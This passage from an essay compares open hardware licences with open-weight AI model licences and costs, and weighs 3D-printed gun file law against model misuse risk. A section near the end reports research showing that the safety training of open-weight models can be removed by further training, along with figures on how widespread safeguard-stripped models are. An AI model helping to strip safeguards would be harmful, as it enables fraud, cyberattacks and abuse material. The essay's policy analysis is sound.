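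Hardware designers had already debated whether to use one licence for a whole project or a separate one for each part, a choice that Weinberg (2020) called "bundling vs breakout". OpenMDW puts everything under one licence, while inno3 prefers separate licences for code, data, weights and documentation. Bundling makes a release easier to license, but users can't tell from the licence what the developer left out, so somebody still has to check the files. The OSI has said that it will review legal documents but not individual AI systems, so under its definition others have to do that checking.

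The licences have not matured either. The Linux Foundation submitted OpenMDW 1.1 to the OSI on 13 August 2026, and Chestek objected three days later that the text makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model. She thought this was impossible, particularly when the training data was undisclosed, and feared that a licensor could treat it as a duty and end the licence of any user who failed. Dolan replied to her wider concerns that a provider can grant only the rights it holds. By the end of the month the reviewers were arguing about how to judge such licences. Luis Villa, a lawyer, complained in the same discussion that one of the OSI's criteria, "software freedom", had no definition and invited endless argument. Two model licences from the National University of Singapore were still awaiting a decision 18 months after their first submission, as Smith (2026)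 acknowledged.

Weinberg's argument applies most strongly to the claim that a whole AI system is open source. It applies less strongly to the G7's Open Weights label, which covers only the weights and the code for running them. An official can check that both are there and then read the licence, much as they would for software.

### Five ways of building on a model

Suppose a developer releases a model's weights as Source under CERN-OHL-S, and a company trains the model further. The company has modified Covered Source. It can keep the new weights private, but if it distributes them, it has to license them under CERN-OHL-S and record what it changed. It is unclear whether it also has to publish the data it used. The new weights are modified Source, but they are also a Product because they arise from processing the old weights, and the company needed the new data to make them. If the licence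 does require publishing that data, a hospital that could not publish its patients' records could never share a version of the model trained on them.

inno3's note for reciprocal software licences handles this better, because it accepts a description of the data. It also does not make distributors acquire materials that they never had.

Developers sometimes publish the results of further training as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load alongside the original model. The adapter does not contain the original weights, so it resembles a finished wheel that a car maker buys and bolts on. CERN-OHL-S is unclear about both. Under CERN-OHL-W, the adapter's maker could argue that it is External Material and so can stay closed.

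**A compressed copy** is an easier case. Developers usually compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it needs less memory. Engineers generally prefer to train from the full-precision weights, which makes those the preferred form for modification. Anyone who distributes a compressed copy would therefore have to supply the full weights or, if they are already public, link to them. A company that has trained the model further could not publish only a compressed version. The same term prevents a hardware company from publishing only a blurred photograph of its circuit board, and it would work for weights without any change. Some developers release full and compressed versions under the same terms without being required to. Arcee AI, for example, applies one licence to its Trinity models and to all the compressed versions it releases (*Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*).

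Developers can also **merge two models** that share an architecture, for example by averaging their weights. Under CERN-OHL-S, the merged model counts as a larger work, so it has to carry the licence even if only one of the originals did. This works if the other model has a suitable permissive licence. But if its licence bans certain uses and makes everyone pass the ban on, nobody can satisfy both licences, so nobody may distribute the merged model. CERN-OHL-W would not help much, because it relies on a documented interface like the one on the timing board. Averaging leaves no such interface, since each merged weight depends on both originals.

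Training a model on another model's outputs, which engineers call distillation, copies none of the original's weights. The new model is hard to describe as a modified version of the original, but CERN's definition of a Product includes any "work" that arises from using Covered Source. Mitchell remarked on how broad this is. Taken literally, the definition covers every text the original model writes. A translator who used that model and published a page would have to give each reader the model's weights or an address for them, and a model trained on such pages might also fall under the licence. CERN was writing about circuit boards and presumably did not intend this.

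Licences written for AI models disagree about whether their terms should cover distilled models. The *ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License Version 2.0* (National University of Singapore, 2025), a reciprocal licence, covers distilled models that imitate the original. The permissive ModelGo licences came to exclude them during the OSI's review. Duan (2025) first narrowed their definition in June to models meant to replicate the original's behaviour, then excluded distilled models altogether in December after more comments from reviewers. OpenMDW places no conditions on outputs.

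The remaining case is **a model offered only as an online service**. CERN's definition of Convey, distributing or communicating to the public, is so brief that a user asked on CERN's issue tracker, in *Does "Convey" include selling Covered Source?*, whether it covers sales. A hosting company does not appear to convey the weights, because they stay on its machines while customers send and receive text. The company could be conveying Products if the model's outputs counted as Products, but they would count only under the literal reading that would also cover the translator. Otherwise, the company could improve the model and sell access to it without publishing anything.

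The GNU Affero General Public License closed the same gap in software by requiring anyone who runs a modified program as a network service to offer its users the source code. The NUS licence similarly counts online access to a model as distribution, so a company that hosted a further-trained version would have to give its customers the new weights. Mistral could have used a term like this for Large 4 instead of its hosting clause. Hosting companies could then have sold access without a separate licence, but they would have had to share their improvements. Mistral would have gained those improvements but lost the chance to charge them for hosting.

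### Which clauses carry over?

| Term in CERN-OHL-S | Does it carry over? | On a model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep notices and record changes | Unchanged | Text files can accompany the weights |
| License modified versions on the same terms | Unchanged | Works for further-trained and compressed models |
| Secrecy terms for outside contractors | Unchanged | A company can send unreleased weights to an outside tester |
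| Patents, disclaimers, breach and repair | Unchanged | These do not depend on the kind of file |
| Source and Complete Source | Needs a new definition | Has to say whether training data, or a description of it, goes with the weights |
| Product | Needs a new definition | Has to include or exclude outputs and distilled models |
| Available Component | Needs a new definition | Has to deal with data on sale and with other developers' models |
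| Larger work | Needs a new definition | Has to deal with adapters and merged models |
| Convey | Needs a new definition | Has to include or exclude online services |
| Address displayed on the product | No close counterpart | Weights have no case to print on, and documentation easily goes missing when people copy the file |
| Exemption for physical parts | No counterpart | A weights file has none |

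Most of the terms that carry over to an AI model are ones the CERN licence shares with software licences. The definitions CERN wrote to set boundaries inside a physical machine are hard to apply to a model.

### Where a safety condition would go

CERN-OHL-S contains no safety condition, so a developer who wanted one would have to add it. The developer could amend clause 3.2, which permits modification, to forbid removing a model's safeguards. They could also amend clause 4, which permits making and distributing products, to require a safety test before anyone releases a further-trained version, and clause 2, which sets out the licence's scope, to exclude purposes such as building weapons. They would then have to rename the text, because CERN lets people use its licence only unmodified.

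A ban on certain purposes would break the Open Source Definition's rule against restricting fields of endeavour. A ban on removing safeguards would conflict with its rule that a licence must allow modifications. It would also fail the OSI's AI definition, which requires the freedom to modify a system for any purpose, "including to change its output", because removing a safeguard changes the output. A compulsory safety test would fail the AI definition too if it required somebody's approval, since people must be able to use and share the system without asking permission. A test that developers carried out themselves would be less clearly ruled out, but it would still make the right to share depend on more than passing on notices and source.

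Fontana pointed out in August 2026 that a licence worded to break none of the OSI's specific rules might still not win approval, because the OSI can also reject a licence that does not ensure software freedom. It adopted that policy around 2019, after drafters had argued that it had to approve any licence that did not clearly conflict with a rule. The OSI says that its AI definition does not prevent developers from acting responsibly, and that rules for responsible development, including regulation, are a separate discussion.

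The duty to record changes, already in CERN-OHL-S, is compatible with the Open Source Definition and would be of some use for safety. Anyone who trained the safeguards out of a model and passed it on would have to disclose that, though people who remove safeguards to cause harm have the least reason to comply.

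## How do the costs of copying and making differ between designs and weights?

People who dislike a licence's terms may be able to avoid them by building something equivalent without the licensed files. Katz used this point to make an economic argument against reciprocal hardware licences, separate from his legal objections. He argued that people accept reciprocal terms when rebuilding the work would cost far more than complying, and that this difference in cost is smaller for hardware than for software.

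Katz's example is a company that wants to use the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without sharing its changes under the GPL. The company could study what the kernel does, write a specification and hire many programmers to write a new one. This would not infringe copyright, but it would be very expensive, while the existing kernel costs almost nothing to download. Companies sometimes rebuild a program to avoid a licence. Katz presumes that Google weighed these costs when it wrote Dalvik to replace a version of Java released under the GPL.

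A company that uses an open hardware design still has to pay for materials, parts and assembly, so the free design saves it a smaller share of the total. Katz also thought that a mechanical part is often easier to copy without its drawings than a program is without its code. He accepted that there are exceptions, probably including a device as precise as the White Rabbit switch. He added that reciprocal terms can discourage contributions, because a company that has rebuilt a design can license its own version as it likes and is less likely to contribute to the original than if the terms had been permissive.

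### The argument in symbols

Let M be the cost of making the copies a company wants, and R the cost of independently rebuilding the design. A company that takes the licensed work pays M. A company that rebuilds the work pays M + R, because it still has to make the copies. Taking the licensed work therefore saves this share of the total:

R / (M + R)

For software, M is close to zero and the share is close to 1. For hardware, M is larger and the share is lower.

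The share can be misleading when R is small. R was probably low for the AI-assisted rewrite of chardet. The share was still close to 1 because copying the library costs almost nothing, but this high share did not make rebuilding any harder.

A fuller calculation includes C, the cost of complying. Under a reciprocal licence, this is mainly the profit a company loses when rivals can use its improvements. The calculation should also include the option of breaking the terms, which Katz leaves out of his economic argument. If p is the chance of being caught and L is the resulting loss, the expected penalty is p times L.

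| Option | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Comply with the licence | M + C |
| Rebuild the work | M + R |
| Break the terms | M + pL |

M appears in every row, so it does not affect the choice directly. A company that cares only about money will comply if C is lower than both R and pL. Katz's share still matters indirectly. C, like M, tends to grow with the number of products sold, while the company pays R only once, so a company planning a long production run has more reason to rebuild.

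CERN's reciprocal variants keep L low for a first breach because they allow 30 days to fix it. Being caught therefore mostly means paying C late, and any damages for earlier sales would be hard to assess. If L is only slightly more than C, pL is less than C unless the company is almost certain to be caught. If only money mattered, the company would do best to wait for the notice. Compliance therefore depends heavily on reputation, as Weinberg argues.

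### A timing board

The firm in the earlier example makes 500 timing boards from a laboratory's design. In this illustration, each board costs $200 to make and test, and an independent redesign would take $50,000 of engineers' time. Real prices depend on the parts and the size of the order.

| Boards made | M | R | Share saved by using the open design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $50,000 | 99.6% |
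| 500 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | 2.4% |

A laboratory that wants one board is in almost the same position as someone downloading software. A manufacturer of 10,000 boards could redesign the board for an extra $5 per board, which may be less than it would lose by letting competitors use its improvements. Reciprocal licence terms are therefore least effective with high-volume manufacturers.

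The first row is also a little too favourable to the open design. Katz lists other costs that a hardware maker must pay even with free files, including equipment, workspace, testing and certification. Each round of testing and fixing also takes much longer than it does for software.

A firm that breaks the licence terms on a board it sells runs some risk of being caught, because any buyer can open the case and compare the board with the published files. The risk is much lower if the firm copies only a small part of the circuit or sells the board inside a sealed machine.

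### A trillion-parameter model

At 4 bits each, the trillion weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 500 gigabytes. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about 67 minutes.

Kimi K3 is a larger example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The download is 1.56 terabytes because, as a Hugging Face user explains, the developer stored some of the weights more precisely. Downloading it would take about three and a half hours on the same connection.

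Running a model takes more equipment than downloading it. The compressed version of Large 4 needs four processors, while Moonshot recommends 64 or more for Kimi K3, as Yotta Labs (2026) reports.

Training takes far more computing. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral trained Large 4 on its 3,800 processors for roughly two months. That is about 5.5 million processor-hours, which four processors would take about 156 years to complete. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the training would cost about $16 million.

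This is close to the average for well-known models. Hugging Face's *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the final training of a "notable model" between 2022 and 2025 at around $18 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI to show that the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023.

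R should also include the work that comes before the final run. Hugging Face says experiments and data generation can double the computing bill. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of released models. Staff are a further cost, and Franzen reports that Mistral's science team has grown to roughly 300 people.

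Even at the low estimate of $16 million, if a download costs $100 in storage and network charges, it saves more than 99.999 per cent of the cost of obtaining the model. Renting four processors for a year at the same assumed price would add about $105,000 to M, and the share saved would still be over 99 per cent. By Katz's measure, a large model is like software, although it needs expensive hardware to run.

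The high cost of rebuilding a model doesn't ensure that people will comply with its licence. It stops most people from training their own version of Large 4, but they can still download it and break the terms. A company that advertises access to the model is easy to find, so p may be quite high for Mistral's hosting clause. It is close to zero for somebody who runs the weights privately. L is uncertain in both cases, because the developer probably has no copyright in the weights.

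Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Mistral, Meta and many others, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories want governments to leave open-weight models largely unrestricted, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

Users can also switch to another developer's model, which costs much less than rebuilding one. Mistral describes Large 4 as effectively tied with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on an index of coding work. If a hosting company finds Mistral's terms too expensive and GLM-5.3's acceptable, it can offer GLM-5.3 instead. What Mistral can charge for a hosting licence therefore depends more on how good the next-best open model is than on what Large 4 cost to train.

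### Training on another model's outputs

The estimate of R is for a rival that starts with nothing, but a rival can also learn from a finished model by distillation. Engineers send the finished model many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to give similar ones. The answers replace some of the examples that the engineers would otherwise have to write, buy or generate. Like Katz's imaginary kernel, the new model imitates the original without copying it.

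Developers already use distillation routinely. The Microsoft letter calls it "a widely used technique" for improving and evaluating models, and distinguishes it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Many of the signatories build models and may benefit from distillation, so the letter is better evidence that the practice is common than that it is harmless.

Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing went on experiments, data generation and other research. If that is right, a rival that already knew what worked could in principle skip most of it, as Epoch AI points out, although the estimate covers one company in one year. Distillation gives the rival only part of that knowledge. It supplies training examples and shows what a good answer looks like, but it does not reveal how the original developer designed or trained the model. The rival must also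 pay for its own final training run.

Developers with much smaller budgets stay close to the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to an article by Epoch AI. Yet Mozilla estimated in 2026 that open models were only about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they could complete.

These figures show that followers can build strong models for less, but not how much of the saving comes from distillation. Epoch AI emphasises that developers with less computing power can use it more efficiently. Moonshot, for instance, says that changes to Kimi K3's architecture made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, Kimi K2.

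A lower R weakens a developer's position even if Katz's share barely changes. If Mistral asked a hosting company for $5 million for a licence, the company would pay rather than spend $16 million training a similar model. If distillation and published research cut the cost of training to $2 million, the company would be better off training its own, provided its customers accepted a somewhat weaker model. The share saved by downloading would still be over 99.99 per cent.

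A licence can forbid distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers, but the developer would struggle to detect it once the weights are public. When a model is available only as a hosted service, the developer can see unusual patterns of questions and close the account. People who have downloaded the weights can generate as many answers as they like on their own machines, so the developer would have to infer distillation from similarities between the two models.

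An open-weight release also removes much of the need for distillation. Anyone who accepts the licence terms can train the original weights further, which usually costs far less than training a new model. Distillation remains useful to people who want to avoid those terms, or to get a smaller model or a different architecture.

### Copying, running, modifying and rebuilding

People often call a design or a model "replicable" without saying whether they mean copying the file, making or running the thing, modifying it, or rebuilding it from nothing. The costs differ widely:

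| Task | Circuit board | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the file | Seconds or minutes | About 67 minutes at 4 bits per weight |
| Make or run the thing | Parts and assembly for every board | Four processors for the compressed version |
| Modify it | Edit the files, then make and test a prototype | Train the weights further, usually on more processors than it takes to run them |
| Rebuild it from nothing | Measure a board, redraw the circuit and test prototypes | 3,800 processors for about two months, plus data and staff |

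Someone who downloads an open-weight model can copy, run and modify it, but usually can't rebuild it, because developers rarely describe the training data in full. By contrast, a skilled engineer who has a circuit board can often work out its circuit without the design files.

Copying a circuit design or a model's weights involves no physical step at which anyone could intervene, but making a board from the design does. Ayass and Serrano write that a manufacturer "will necessarily enter the game at some point". For every batch, a factory receives the files, orders particular parts and produces an object that somebody has to ship. The factory could refuse an order or ask what the board is for. Hobbyists can make simple boards at home, but a dense board like the one in the White Rabbit switch needs specialised equipment.

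Running a model also requires physical equipment, but that equipment is not specific to the model. A data centre operator who rents out four processors may not know whether the customer is running Large 4 or another model, and the customer can load a different one an hour later.

The closest hardware equivalent to weights is the FPGA, which an engineer can reconfigure without going back to a factory. Katz placed FPGAs next to software on a scale from the "softest" things to the "hardest", ending with stormtrooper helmets and Michelangelo's *David*. Weights belong at the soft end, while an ordinary circuit board is further towards the hard end.

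Modifying a model also takes general-purpose processors. The most conspicuous physical step is training a model from scratch, because few organisations can assemble thousands of processors and run them for months. An open-weight release lets everyone else skip it. Before Mistral published Large 4, anyone who wanted their own copy would have needed to train a similar model on thousands of processors. Now they need four processors to run the compressed version, and better compression could reduce that number further.

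## How does the potential for misuse differ between designs and weights?

Once a file is public, people who want to do harm can download it as easily as anyone else. This matters little for most open hardware, because a design such as a timing board is hard to use as a weapon. The exception is files for 3D-printed guns, which American authorities have tried to restrict since 2013. These files are the closest hardware precedent for models that people could misuse.

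### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a 3D printer could make one, and the gun had no serial number for the police to trace. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to remove the files. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, explains that the department treated them as technical data under its rules on arms exports. On this view, posting a file on an open website amounts to exporting it, because foreigners can download it.

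The department did not need a copyright, a patent, a contract or Wilson's consent to make this argument. But in 2018 it settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to approve the files for "unlimited distribution" in any form, according to the text quoted by Snopes (2018).

In January 2020 the US government moved many firearms and their designs from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's rules normally exempt anything already published, so the move could have freed gun files from export control. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prevented this by keeping control over certain gun-making files posted online. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), a court order delayed the change for these files until 26 May 2021.

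Export rules do not stop one American from sending a gun file to another inside the country. New Jersey tried to stop this under state law. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for public nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website but mailed them to customers on USB drives until November, when New Jersey made distribution a crime. The new law bans giving an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or part of one. It also bans unlicensed people from printing guns.

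Defense Distributed put the files back online in 2020, but it now screens people who request them. It refuses anyone outside the United States, and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The release was once open, but export law and criminal law have made it close to gated access.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that New Jersey was restricting free speech. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the court that computer code can count as speech, but that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent does not. To decide, a judge has to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates. The complaint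 contained too few facts about the files for the court to apply this test, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add more.

The court never decided whether the files were speech, and a fuller complaint might get further. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, reads the ruling too broadly when it says the decision confirms that the Constitution does not prevent states from restricting such files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that technology companies now have a better chance of winning free-speech protection for code, if they can show that it is expressive.

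In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asked whether the constitutional protection of speech covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can request a response, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site.

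If other courts adopt the Third Circuit's test, it will probably favour governments that want to restrict weights, because people load weights to make a computer do something rather than read them to learn what their author thinks. Training code has a better claim to protection as speech, because programmers read it.

Other authorities have targeted different stages between file and gun. California's attorney general and the city attorney of San Francisco sued several distributors of gun files on 6 February 2026, as reported in AmmoLand's *Gatalog Sued By California Over 3D Gun CAD Files* (2026). New York's law aims to use technical means to stop printers from making guns. The federal government regulated parts and kits for untraceable guns, but on 17 August 2026 a judge in Texas held that rule unconstitutional, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional,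 US judge rules* (2026). The decision did not concern files, but Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun*, thinks it raises new questions about laws like New York's.

### Did a licence play any part?

None of these measures relied on a licence term. Copyright came up in two private disputes, but neither was about keeping guns away from dangerous people.

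One copyright dispute began when a designer called his printable ammunition magazine "The Everytown Mag" and another put Everytown's logo on a design. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that Everytown claimed copyright infringement and the defendants settled by agreeing to remove the infringing files from two websites. The claim rested on the name and the logo, so it would not have covered the same magazine under a different name.

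The other dispute was about money. Matthew Larosiere, a lawyer who designs guns, sued Wilson for selling his files without permission through DEFCAD, a website that charges $60 a year. He told the trade site 3D Printing Industry (*3D Printed Gunfight*) that he did not object to people printing the guns and only wanted Wilson to stop selling the drawings. Wilson replied that copyright does not protect the design of useful objects. Larosiere answered that a useful object has to be physical, so a digital model of a gun can still be protected. Weinberg sided with Wilson and thought it would be bad policy to extend copyright to files for purely functional objects. A copyright case involving both camps reached another federal appeals court in April 2026, according to Justia's *Defense Distributed, et al v. John Elik, et al* (2026).

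Wilson describes the Liberator's licence as an "immanent critique" of open hardware licences, most of which he considers unenforceable. Even an enforceable licence would not have helped New Jersey, because the licensor decides what a licence forbids, and Wilson wanted people to have the files. A government that wants to restrict a file against its publisher's wishes has to use the law.

### A gun file and a general-purpose model

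A gun file is useful for making one kind of gun, which is why New Jersey could define the files it banned by what they do. When Defense Distributed objected that the words "may be used" were too vague, the Third Circuit answered that the law covered only a narrow category of files. The same wording would not work for weights. A model that summarises a hospital's records can also write fraudulent emails, so a ban on weights that "may be used" for fraud would cover every capable model. A law on weights would need a different criterion, such as a measured level of ability at a dangerous task.

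Somebody with the design file for a 3D-printed gun still needs a printer, plastic, ammunition and some skill, and must print each gun separately. How much more a person needs after downloading model weights depends on the harm they intend. Fraud and disinformation consist of text and images, which a model can produce in any quantity. Breaking into computer systems takes more skill, although a capable model can do part of the work. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory practice, and a model's advice replaces only some of that. The cost of running a very large model may also deter people, though it would deter a lone fraudster more than a government.

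People adapt both hardware designs and model weights. Many American gun designs combine printed parts with conventional ones that people in other countries cannot get. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, told 3D Printing Industry that designers abroad see this as a limitation. Designing around a missing part takes engineering and physical tests, whereas changing how a model behaves takes only data and computing. Once somebody has published an altered model, others can use it without any skill in training models.

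Nobody can recall a gun file or a set of weights once it has been released. When Defense Distributed emptied its website in 2018, people who already had the files kept them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, emphasises that the same holds for weights. But old weights may become less dangerous in some fields, whereas a 2013 pistol file still makes the same pistol. For example, if defenders use newer models to find and repair the software flaws that an old model can exploit, the old model becomes much less useful to attackers.

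Weights are also much more useful to defenders than designs are. The police can learn little from a gun file beyond what a printed part looks like. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own machines to search its software for flaws, without showing the code to another company. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an assessment by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data among the legitimate professional uses of open models.

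### Marginal risk

Not all the harm that people do with a released file is a result of the release, since some of them would have found another way. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what is already available. If H is the harm expected over some period, then:

marginal risk = H (with the release) − H (without the release)

Suppose criminals would commit 100 successful frauds next year with their existing tools, and 104 if somebody also published a new model. They would use the new model in 30 of the 104. Its marginal risk is 4 frauds, because the other 26 would have happened anyway.

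The potential for misuse depends heavily on what people could do without the release. An American who can legally buy a better pistol in a shop gains little from the Liberator files. The files offer more to someone who is barred from owning a gun or lives in a country with strict gun laws. For weights, the alternatives include textbooks, search engines and earlier open-weight models. Closed models, which developers offer only as a hosted service, are also an alternative to the extent that criminals can get round their safeguards.

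Marginal risk can mislead when there are many releases. If ten developers in turn publish slightly better models and each adds 4 frauds, together they add 40, yet each can truthfully say its own release made little difference. A developer who expects a rival to publish a similar model next month can also argue that its release only brings the harm forward by a month, and the rival can argue the same.

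### What open-weight models can do

Estimating marginal risk directly would require testing what each model can do in dangerous fields and comparing that with the alternatives. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that developers varied widely in how they did this. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral's framework covered input filtering but no further capability testing.

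Özcan and colleagues also drew on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which the British government coordinated with contributions from experts from 30 countries. They described a broad consensus that future models were highly likely to give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, in tasks from creating new pathogens to automating cyberattacks. They acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that without systematic testing, people might notice a dangerous threshold only after somebody had published a model that crossed it.

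The gap between open and closed models is a rougher guide. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Mozilla's 2026 estimate of about 4.4 months measures something different, so the gap may have narrowed less than the two figures suggest. But in July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

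If open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months, the safeguards on a closed model keep most people from using a new dangerous ability for about that long. After that, somebody may publish weights with the same ability. Defenders can use the interval to repair software, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. The lag on dangerous tasks may also differ from the lag on ordinary ones, especially if a developer leaves certain material out of the training data.

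### How well safeguards survive further training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. On a hosted service, they can also filter inputs and outputs and close accounts. Somebody who runs the weights privately faces only the safeguards trained into the model, and can try to train them away.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models for this weakness. They defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). The result shows that the models could be made to help, but not how useful the help would be. A weak model may be of little use to a criminal even without safeguards, but the same failure in a model near the frontier matters a great deal.

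People outside laboratories also remove safeguards. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to lack safeguards. He said offenders already use open models to make images of child sexual abuse, and prefer them because they run offline, where there is little chance of moderation.

In January 2026, Reuters reported that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the controls of the large platforms. Hundreds of these models had their safeguards removed, according to Vicens in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. Removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but by May it had become much easier and more popular, according to WYSU's public radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*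 (2026).

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which adapting a model for an ordinary purpose weakened its safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that trained Mistral Large 4 on its own records could weaken its safeguards without noticing.

Developers have had some success with filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper estimates that carefully selecting the data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. Still, current methods resist only a few dozen steps of hostile training, or a couple of hundred at best. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and ordinary further training can take thousands. Filtering makes misuse harder and may stop a casual user, but a determined one can still overcome it.

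A developer deciding whether to publish weights should estimate the marginal risk of the model without its safeguards, because tests of the model as released only measure how it responds to users who leave the safeguards in place.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 started a public argument over these questions. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the government could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) links the accusation to Anthropic's fear that foreign developers have secretly trained on its largest models.

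On 24 July an industry group published the open letter hosted by Microsoft. About 270 companies and other organisations have signed it, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they oppose prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

Supporters' main security argument for publishing weights is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. This is most convincing for computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. Even there, defenders have to install every important repair, because an attacker can exploit any system that lacks one. A closed, hosted model can also help defenders find flaws, so the argument supports wide access to capable models more than publication of their weights. Publication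 makes the most difference to defenders who cannot send their data to another company, or whose hosted model refuses to do security work.

The signatories also expect openness to make AI safer, because more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as they do with open source software. Outside researchers do need weights for much of this work, as the Waterloo tests did. But people install software security fixes to protect themselves, whereas a model's safeguards restrain the person using it. Somebody who wants to do harm can keep using the version without them.

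They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders can steal or misuse them and may be unable to see how they fail. Theft is a serious concern because nobody could recall stolen weights either. The risk of theft is a reason for developers to guard their weights better, but it does not make publishing them safer.

The signatories' proposal to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" is the hardest to reconcile with what they concede about recall. Waiting for evidence works well when the maker can withdraw the product, but everybody who wants a model's weights may have them by the time the harm is clear. Özcan and colleagues warn for this reason that waiting could be a serious mistake. But restricting a harmless model also does harm, because researchers, small companies and hospitals lose a tool they could have run themselves.

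Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only to a ban on business use. A ban on hosting or publishing dangerous weights might at least make them harder for amateurs to find.

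Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger. His second concern is misuse, and he thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk than closed ones because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them.

Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. The imbalance is plausible, because a government cannot vaccinate a population as fast as a company can update a program. But Amodei presents it as a worry and does not measure how much an open-weight model would add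 to what an attacker could already do. He accepts that testing should settle the question.

Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would produce the evidence that both sides lack. If a closed model failed, its developer could add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and apply again. But an open-weight developer might have no way to pass, because anyone can remove the model's safeguards, so the same test could work as a ban on the most capable open-weight models. Amodei hopes that new training methods will prevent this, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules.

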